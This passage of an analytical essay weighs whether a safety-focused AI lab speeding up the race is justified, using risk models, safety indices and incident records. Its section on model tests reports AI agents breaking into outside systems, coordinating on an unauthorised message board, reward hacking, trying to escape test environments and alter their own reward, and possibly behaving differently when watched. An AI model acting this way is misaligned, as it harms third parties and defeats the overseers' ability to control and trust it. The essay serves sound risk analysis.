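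The same cut in hazard therefore lowers the risk by more percentage points when the starting risk is low. Taking 0.1 off H lowers a 10 percent risk to about half a percent, but a 75 percent risk only to about 72 percent.

### State risk and step risk

Gan's model of racing labs, which predicts more danger with more labs, also estimates how much difference a month makes. A lab in the model divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the race to 1 at the end. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 months for the second.

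Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard from every later model. In Gan's main setting, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

The danger has two sources. State risk comes from having a dangerous system in use, and it accumulates each month the system stays in use. Step risk comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) attributes the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, calls step risk "transition risk".

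Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

**λ = (h + k × pace) × exp(−S)**

Here h is the state hazard per month at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the pace is the number of units gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger is at its full level when S is zero, and it halves with each 0.69 added to S.

If safety knowledge stayed fixed, slowing down would leave the step risk unchanged, because the lab would still pass through the same levels. It would increase the state risk, because the lab would spend longer at each level. But slowing down also gives researchers more time to learn before each level, which lowers both kinds of risk. A month of delay reduces total risk if this extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

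### The value of a month

Let x be the share of computing power that the lab spends on capability research. H(x) is the cumulative hazard at that share, and H′(x) is the rate at which it rises as x rises. The rate at which the lab saves months as x rises is τ(x). The value of a month is

**V = H′(x) / τ(x)**

At full speed, the lab spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research. Spending one percentage point more would bring the end of the scale forward by 0.112 months and add about 0.0093 to the cumulative hazard. Dividing the added hazard by the months lost gives a V of 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month.

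V is in units of hazard, so we have to convert it into v. One more month lowers H from 1.39 to 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent. So v is about two percentage points at this setting, eight times the quarter of a point in the invented case.

Gan also gives V for less dangerous scenarios. The last column of the table converts it into percentage points.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Cumulative hazard | V, per month | Fall in the chance from one more month |
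|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 1.39 | 8.3 percent | 2.2 points |
| 25 percent | 0.29 | 1.7 percent | 1.3 points |
| 10 percent | 0.11 | 0.63 percent | 0.6 points |
| 5 percent | 0.05 | 0.31 percent | 0.3 points |

V is nearly five times as high in the first row as in the second, but the fall in probability is less than twice as large. People who disagree widely about the total danger may therefore disagree much less about how many points of risk a lost month adds.

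All of these inputs are judgements about a scenario. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project. The 25 percent comes from another forecasting group, Samotsvety, which in 2022 estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan treats 25 percent as a cautious low estimate because he assumes a full-speed race in his model, and Samotsvety didn't assume one in its forecast.

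The most important input is the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, and sets productivity so that the pause gives the same result. This assumes a drop of about 35 points over a year, or about three points a month. Gan's model is therefore useful for working out how v changes with the circumstances, but it isn't independent evidence that v is high.

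### Rougher estimates

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a much lower figure. Its author starts from a 50 percent risk and estimates that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, or 0.08 points per month. This amounts to assuming that solving alignment would take about 50 years at a steady rate. The author calls the estimates very uncertain and would be content if they were within a factor of ten of the truth.

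Gan's figure of about two points is roughly 25 times the 2022 estimate. The dates explain part of the gap, since the 2022 estimate is an average over decades, while Gan's covers 18 months in which AI improves extremely fast. The 2022 estimate's assumption of steady progress explains another part. Its author expects risk to fall faster when more researchers work on the problem, so a growing field would do much of its work late. If the field did half its work in the last five of the 50 years, those years would remove 25 points, or about 0.4 points per month.

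*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) deals with a related question about science in general. If a programme speeds up science by a year, people spend an extra year in a more dangerous period. The programme can make up for this if better science also permanently lowers the annual risk of extinction by only about 2 percent, from 0.00385 percent to about 0.00377 percent using the domain experts' estimate.

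A small permanent improvement is enough there because it helps in every later year, while the acceleration takes away one year only once. In an AI race, there is much less time to offset the loss. In Gan's 75 percent scenario, a lab whose acceleration takes away one month would have to lower the hazard from every lab by about 6 percent to offset that. This reduction would count toward s.

### When another month adds danger

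If safety research yields nothing, V is negative however fast the labs are going, because slowing down only prolongs the time spent living with dangerous systems. Gan calculates the effect of reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which would stretch the race from 18 months to 30. If the safety research were useless, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points.

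A month of delay also reduces hazard less if the race is short. In the 18-month race, the knowledge gained from one month of delay removes about 10.8 percent of hazard, in the same units as V, and the extra exposure adds about 2.6 percent. If the race lasts nine months with the same total danger, the knowledge removes about as much as before, but the exposure adds 6.4 percent. V then falls from 8.3 percent to about 4.6 percent.

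Extremely productive safety research also lowers V, because it leaves less danger for another month to remove. At full speed, V is close to its peak at the productivity Gan assumed, so if the true productivity is much higher or lower, a month is probably worth less than he calculates.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a general argument that faster growth can lower total risk by shortening exposure to danger. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so moving through the same levels in less time lowers the cumulative hazard. If growth stops while dangerous technology exists, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The paper also argues that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so faster growth can make the hazard start falling sooner.

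Their results for step risk are less favourable to speed. Suppose the monthly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ, and safety policy doesn't change. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard, so the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. A value above 1 seems quite plausible for AI labs, since a lab in a hurry may skip tests or run more experiments than anyone can check.

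In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". The business site 2PM concluded from it that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. But 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the two researchers as saying that faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

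The general argument also fits a single AI lab poorly. In the 2024 version, the basic result requires everything that affects the danger to speed up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample that resembles an AI race, in which a risky technology speeds up but the safeguards still improve on their original schedule. Suppose the hazard is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of the risky technology, t is time, and dividing by (1 + t)² represents the effect of the safeguards. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent, but if A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

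AI tools do little to speed up legislatures and courts. The more our safety depends on safeguards like these, the more risk a lost month adds.

AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, so a month without that help adds risk. The inequality omits this risk because total risk includes only catastrophes that AI causes. Including it would probably change v very little. If other dangers carried a 0.3 percent risk per year and AI could remove all of it, another month of waiting would add 0.025 percentage points.

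### How people use the time

The benefit of a delay depends heavily on how the labs use it. Gan's two papers include several ways to reach the end of the scale 12 months late.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 75 percent |
| Every lab does capability research more slowly, with the usual 5 percent of computing power for safety | 47 percent |
| The lab pauses for a year at the start, with the usual safety research and no growth in computing power | 40 percent |
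| The lab pauses for a year at the start, moves the freed computing power to safety, then follows its original pace | 15 percent |
| The lab spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original pace with all spare computing power still on safety | 2 percent |

The 40 percent figure is Gan's starting judgement, and the other figures are results. The last row is hard to imagine at a real company, because customers would receive nothing for 30 months.

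When a lab speeds up the race, the world mostly loses ordinary months, in which rivals would have kept racing and spent their usual small share on safety. The 47 percent row is the closest match, and there each of the 12 months lowers risk by about 2.3 points. The lower rows show how much the time could reduce risk if labs devoted it to safety. If they wouldn't have, losing it adds much less risk.

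Each additional month also lowers the risk by less than the one before. If the labs in Gan's model agreed on the speed that was best for them as a group, the race would last 69 months and carry a 6 percent risk. Lengthening the race from 30 months to 69 lowers the risk by about one percentage point per month on average, but the last month lowers it by only about a quarter of a point.

Labs can also offset part of a safety gain by racing harder. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept to their original speed, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by spending more on capability research, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

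### Early months and late months

Within the race, a pause is worth more at the start than at the end. Gan calculates the hazard that a short pause saves, per month, as

**knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still**

At the start, a one-month pause for ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge. The hazard still ahead is 1.39, and the pause itself adds only 0.002. Overall, the pause cuts the hazard by about 0.117, which lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 72 percent. Near the end, little hazard lies ahead and the current system is already very dangerous. From month 15.9 on, pausing for ordinary safety research raises the risk.

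This ranking assumes that the danger ends with the race, when AI surpasses human scientists. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late in the race still protects people afterwards, and late delays can be worth more.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that for many of the assumptions he considers, the best strategy is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A later pause could be better if researchers learn much more from stronger models. Gan tests this by letting safety research become three times as productive during the race. With that change alone, the best date for a 12-month pause is still the first day. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best date moves to the tenth month. Even then, waiting helps only a little, since the risk falls to 27 percent instead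 of 30.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and he counts the benefits to people already alive. On that view, a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explains that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk, so his support for moving quickly is not evidence that v is low.

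Gan's model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it doesn't cover 2022, when Anthropic held back the first Claude, but his formula is still useful. In 2022, keeping AI at its current level was nearly safe and almost all of the danger lay ahead, so the value of a month depended on how much useful knowledge researchers could gain in it. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about the dangers from the models of that time, the month was worth little.

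Suppose a month of safety research in 2022 produced a tenth as much knowledge as a month during the race, and half of that was out of date by the time the race began. In the 75 percent scenario, losing the 2022 month would add about 0.15 points of risk, compared with about three points for losing a month at the start of the race.

That calculation assumes the world lost a month of research at the 2022 level. But if a product launch in 2022 moved every later date forward by a month, researchers still had all of 2022. The loss depends on how safety improves. If researchers learn mainly from the models available to them, they lost little, because they spent a month less with weak models and just as long with each stronger one. If safety depends more on the number of trained researchers and on new laws, which take years to build up, they lose the last month before dangerous systems arrive. For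 example, a law that takes effect in June 2030 doesn't help against a system that arrives in May.

If an early speedup fades before dangerous systems arrive, that reduces a, and we shouldn't lower v for the same reason.

### Spare computing power

Some OpenAI researchers defended early scaling as a way to prevent a sudden jump later. Their argument assumes that if labs hold back while computing power keeps growing, a large amount of unused capacity will build up, and AI could improve dangerously fast when somebody uses it. Using the chips as they arrive would spread progress out and give researchers and lawmakers weaker systems to learn from. If that is right, a lab that sped up early would have lost some months that mattered little for safety but gained later months that mattered more.

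Gan's equations show how this could happen. Suppose a lab pauses for 12 months at the start of the race while its computing power keeps growing, then goes back to spending half of that power on capability research. It finishes only about five months late, and it gets through the second half of the scale, where most of the danger is, in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has warned that an international agreement could leave computing power unused and lead to a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

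In Gan's model, though, catching up quickly isn't harmful. The 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the lab later spends less time with each dangerous system. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead. These results assume that step risk is proportional to speed, as when ζ is 1. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, catching up quickly could be harmful.

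One reply to the argument for early scaling is that labs don't have to spend spare computing power on speed. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that waits a year can follow its original path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety research. This is how the risk falls to 2 percent in the last row of the earlier table. But a lab in a race can't count on its rivals to do the same, so the reply depends on an agreement or a law.

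Early scaling might also create more computing power than it uses up, because its commercial success pays for more chips. Gan assumes computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do, so his model can't include this effect. If the AI boom made computing power grow faster, early scaling could leave more capacity for a sudden jump later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing an early month adds 0.15 points of risk and losing a month during the race adds two. Twelve months of early acceleration then add 1.8 points. If the early scaling also uses up spare computing power and makes the race four months longer, that removes eight points, so total risk falls by 6.2. If the boom makes the race one month shorter instead, total risk rises by 3.8 points. At these values, the change in the length of the race matters more than the lost early months.

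## How much safer is the lab than whoever would replace it?

If the lab is certain to take a rival's place, a safety margin, m, of five percentage points would offset 50 months of acceleration at a tenth of a point of added risk per lost month, but only two and a half months at two points per month. Nobody has measured m either, and its size depends heavily on who the replacement is.

### Three possible replacements

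People who call Anthropic safer than "the others" may be comparing it with the average rival, the next company in line, or a developer in another country. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The institute's expert panel graded nine AI companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), and Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

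| Compared with | Score | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight other companies | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese company | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek, another Chinese company | 0.47 | 2.19 |

Anthropic's lead over the average is four times its lead over OpenAI. The average is a poor guide to m because low-scoring companies pull it down even if they would never have taken Anthropic's place. The French company Mistral, for example, came last with 0.33, but it is hard to imagine Mistral reaching the frontier just because Anthropic wasn't there.

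OpenAI is the obvious replacement. It had the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026, so it would have led immediately if Anthropic had disappeared that month.

A Chinese developer would have needed longer. In early September, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 on Epoch's index, which put K3 nearly ten points, or about eight months, behind the leader. These figures compare released models, so the real gap could be larger if American companies are holding back better ones. Chinese developers who train on Claude's answers would also slow down without new Claude models.

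Like the authoritarian powers in Amodei's essay, a Chinese company matters mainly if every leading American company stops, not if only Anthropic is missing.

The right m for Anthropic is an average over the possible replacements, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose Anthropic's system would carry a 15 percent risk, OpenAI's 17, Google's 18 and a Chinese developer's 25. If their chances of taking Anthropic's place are 60, 30 and 10 percent, then

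**m = 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.1 points**

The Chinese developer accounts for about a third of this margin even though it is the least likely replacement. If its chance were only 2 percent and OpenAI's were 68 percent, m would be about 2.5 points. If all three were equally likely, m would be 5 points.

Kimi K3 also has open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained model, run it and try to remove its safeguards. This limits how long a careful company's protections against misuse can help. If an open model matches Claude's knowledge of biology eight months later, Claude's filters have kept that knowledge from would-be attackers for about eight months. Governments could use the time to prepare, but after that the filters protect much less. (Epoch's index measures general ability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.)

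### What the grades measure

The institute's seven reviewers used 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern catastrophic risk, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and has a credible plan for controlling AI that exceeds human ability. Others cover watermarks, user privacy and the treatment of whistleblowers. The reviewers judged each company against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

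| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI get the same letter grades for risk assessment and existential safety, the domains closest to catastrophic risk. Based on the letter grades, about 85 percent of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, current harms and information sharing. Governance matters for m because a company whose staff can safely report problems is more likely to catch a dangerous one. But publishing a chatbot's instructions, a form of information sharing, doesn't make a superhuman system safer.

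The reviewers' comments fit this reading. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", and several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI. The institute also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only slightly on the largest risks.

Anthropic's lead may also partly reflect how much it publishes. The institute relies mainly on public information and a survey of the companies, and it acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey. Its F grade is a good reason not to trust the company, but may overstate how much more dangerous its models are than Claude.

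Stelling and colleagues found a clearer gap in the companies' written safety policies. Anthropic scored 34 percent, compared with a median of 18 and a low of 8 for Cohere, a Canadian company. Anthropic did especially well on having an executive in charge of risk, where it scored 75 percent and the median company scored zero. But the researchers found that measures against loss of control, the danger for which many people most want a careful lab, were badly underdeveloped across the industry.

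A better policy lowers risk only if the company still follows it when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study (version 3 took effect in February 2026), and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. If every leading company drops this promise, it no longer distinguishes them.

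Outsiders see a bigger difference in the companies' cultures, though culture is harder to score. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that talking to its technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other labs. But he also finds that much of the company doesn't share this culture and expects to muddle through by being better organised than its rivals. He thinks OpenAI's problems are more serious. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had just resigned in protest, and OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. This is one well-connected commentator's impression, but grades based on documents tend to miss this kind of evidence. It supports a positive m against OpenAI but doesn't show how large m is.

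### What the models did under test

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

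Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models.

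The misconfiguration is only a partial excuse. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic's own analysis also pointed to the models themselves, which tended to explain away evidence that contradicted their first assumption and were reckless in pursuing a goal. A model that keeps acting as if it is in a simulation, despite evidence to the contrary, could do serious damage in the real world.

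OpenAI's incident involved far more agents and an alarming degree of coordination, while Anthropic had more separate incidents. These counts are a poor way to rank the companies, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It found the fourth only because, while preparing material for METR, it came across transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

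Suppose two labs each have ten incidents, and one finds and publishes nine of them while the other finds three. The more diligent lab looks three times as dangerous, although the true number is the same. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, so we can't assume that companies notice everything their models do.

An outside tester avoids part of this problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This counts against the view that Anthropic's models are better behaved.

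To compare the models from these counts, we need to know how many runs each had and whether their tasks were equally likely to prompt misbehavior. If the runs were evenly divided and no run had more than one such action, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 28 percent of its runs and Sol in 3 percent. If Mythos 5 had 100 of the runs, the rates would be 17 and 9 percent. A more capable model may also get further when attempting the same misbehavior, so a low count can reflect lower capability as well as a weaker tendency to misbehave.

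Anthropic has warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). An eval is a test of a model's behaviour, and small choices in its design can change the result. Even so, the British figures count slightly against Anthropic on this kind of behaviour.

Some of the trouble seems to come from how companies train models, which may be similar across the industry. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach. ITmedia reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and alter its own reward. It had behaved less dangerously before that training.

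In February, Anthropic reversed three days of training after seeing signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview. In April, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it reviewed them, and it found faults in more than 10 percent. The review is evidence of care, though the faults suggest it came late. We would learn something about m if we knew that OpenAI had found faults in, say, 5 percent or 30 percent of its own environments after an equally thorough search.

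### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic also estimates the catastrophic risk from its own models. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR has reviewed several parts of these reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR (2026) still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence.

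METR could examine a private version of the August report and a large amount of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's work was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

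Both times, METR agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's published case weaker or more reassuring than it should have been. That is a reason to be sceptical when Anthropic's leaders say how much safer the company is than its rivals, since they know even less about the rivals.

The reviews also count in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, and METR published its criticism in the same month that Anthropic planned to go public. Anthropic redacted some details, which limited what METR could say about the size of the speedup. Anthropic also had the right to veto an earlier review of the misalignment section of its risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. They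 based that review only on Anthropic's report, so it checks the company's reasoning more than its facts.

Other parts of Anthropic's record are less impressive. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't. Openness to METR doesn't clearly distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, its most likely replacement, because METR also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers preferred OpenAI's external testing to Anthropic's, though they finished their review before Anthropic gave METR this access.

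The August report also weakens the best evidence for a safety margin, the strict filters against biological weapons that drove away some of Anthropic's customers. The Next Web reports that those filters didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, so the filters are still some evidence of a margin.

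Even a perfect risk report on Claude would give only one of the two numbers needed to calculate m. If Anthropic's model carried a 0.5 percent risk and OpenAI's carried a 0.6 percent risk, both could fairly be called low, and m would be 0.1 percentage points.

Today's models may also be a poor guide to the decisive system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched could behave differently once it is powerful enough that oversight no longer constrains it.

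The companies could change too. Anthropic lost part of a lead of several months by delaying Mythos. If another delay could lose it the whole race, its leaders may decide not to delay. Or the system might be so obviously frightening that OpenAI becomes just as careful, which would also shrink m. Both companies paused some of their training after the attacks of 2026, so fear could plausibly make them more alike.

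### If nobody can make superhuman AI safe

Some critics think this search for small differences misses the point, because no lab can make superhuman AI safe with anything like current methods. If Anthropic and OpenAI would both lose control of such a system, the outcome is the same whichever of them builds it, and m is close to zero.

Anthropic's defenders might answer that a careful lab could have its AI systems do much of the safety research. The critics reply that spending more computing power on this wouldn't help, because we can't trust a superhuman AI to work on its own control, and an AI that isn't superhuman can't solve a problem that has defeated human researchers.

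The dilemma leaves out a range of abilities in which AI could be useful without being uncontrollable, though how wide that range is remains unknown. A system could be better than people at some kinds of research while still too weak to escape their control, and thousands of copies working at once might make progress that no single researcher could. People can also check some results more easily than they can produce them. The plan could still fail, for example if a system quietly did its safety work badly.

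Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but its approaches can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. A careful lab also has little advantage if the problems turn out to be easy, because a careless one would solve them too. So m depends mostly on how likely the middle case is.

Invented numbers show how this works:

| Difficulty of making superhuman AI safe | Risk with the careful lab | Risk with its replacement | Difference |
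|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 percent | 3 percent | 1 point |
| Hard, but within a careful lab's reach | 30 percent | 45 percent | 15 points |
| Beyond any lab's reach | 95 percent | 96 percent | 1 point |

Someone who gives the three cases chances of 30, 40 and 30 percent gets an m of 6.6 points, while someone who gives them 10, 10 and 80 percent gets 2.4. They could agree about everything Anthropic and OpenAI have done and still get values of m that differ by a factor of almost three. Someone who ruled out the middle case would still get an m of one point, because the careful lab is slightly safer in the other two cases.

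The pessimistic view also applies less well to catastrophes that don't need a superhuman system. An ordinary model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a company can reduce that danger with filters and access controls. If such weapons make up much of the total risk, a lab can be meaningfully safer than its replacement even if nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

A careful lab could also be safer in the worst case by recognising that the system can't be made safe and refusing to build it. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this. But stopping would prevent the catastrophe only if the other labs stopped too. If OpenAI built the system a few months later, Anthropic's refusal would have delayed the catastrophe only by those months.

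## Does safety count only in the lab that builds the decisive system?

The value of a careful lab's safety margin depends on how many systems can determine the outcome. People in this dispute make three different assumptions about this, often without saying which.

### One system, any system, or many

In the first picture, a single system determines the outcome. Whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability either keeps control of it and can prevent everyone else's disasters, or loses control and causes the catastrophe. A losing lab's systems add no danger, so e is close to zero, and its influence counts only if it reaches the winner. Let d be the number of points by which the lab's influence makes a winning rival safer. The left side of the inequality is then

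**q × m + (1 − q) × d**

Suppose m is five points, d is one, and the lab has a one in four chance of winning. It removes 1.25 points of risk through its own care and 0.75 through its influence, for a total of two. If its chance rises to one in two, it removes three. That extra point is the best argument for staying ahead, but it is easy to lose. If a lost month adds two points of risk, a lab that speeds everyone up by two weeks to improve its odds cancels the gain.

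In the second picture, any sufficiently powerful system can cause the catastrophe, whichever lab is ahead, so one lab's care doesn't protect anyone from the others. This is why the newcomer in the four-lab arithmetic lowered risk only by taking a rival's place. Influence over rivals matters more here than in the first picture, because making each of three rivals one point safer removes nearly three points of risk. Catastrophe could also come long after someone has built artificial general intelligence safely, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out.

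In the third picture, the outcome depends on many systems and on the institutions around them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways this could go badly. Rapid advances might disrupt one part of society after another until society can't recover, or competition might push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until institutions no longer respond to human control. The second outcome could happen even if every system did exactly what its user wanted, so a lab with very well-behaved models might have an m near zero for this danger.

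A lab that never leads can still matter in the third picture, through s. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends putting responsible people in charge of AI development, building AI tools for collective decisions, and designing new institutions early. A lab in fourth place could help with the last two, and so could a university or a government.

Failure is also more final than success, although the first picture treats them as equally final. A system that escapes control could settle the outcome for everyone, however close the second lab was. But a lab that keeps its system under control hasn't settled the outcome unless it can also keep the next lab from losing control of its own. Doing so probably requires a large lead and certainly requires some power to stop others.

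### Whether a small lead can become a large one

The usual argument for a decisive lead starts with AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that whoever builds such AI first could turn a small lead into one that nobody can overcome. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that on this theory the first such model "might be the last". He doubts the theory and expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve.

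*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, notes that a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit at least ten years into one.

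The faster progress is, the larger the capability gap that a four-month lead produces. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap is about 4.7 points. If progress went three times as fast and the rival followed the same path four months behind, the gap would be 14 points, which is more than the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. At ten times the pace, it would be 47 points.

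Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, it is if

**return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1**

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. They put the first factor at about 1, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on Epoch's index has to make AI research more than about 15 percent more productive.

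For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points over the period Cunningham and colleagues used, so their estimate implies a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

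But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would have been 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if progress passes the threshold, it might not stay above it for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and then has to wait for the rest. For example, AI can at most double the speed of software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency. The acceleration might also be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A lab could then have an enormous lead in programming without being much better at anything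 that would let it stop its rivals.

A lead could also grow without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies in which wider use of AI helps to improve it, and better AI leads to wider use. Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each shrink at 20 percent a year on their own. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when the product of the two effects' strengths exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

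The two economies drew apart in about four fifths of Sytsma's simulations. This shows that a lasting lead, as in the first picture, is possible, but not that it is likely. Nobody has measured the two strengths, so he drew both at random from between 0 and 1, and about 83 percent of such draws would exceed 0.04. The simulations also model whole economies. A gap between two companies should close more easily, because OpenAI can hire Anthropic's staff and buy from the same chip makers.

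### How long companies have led

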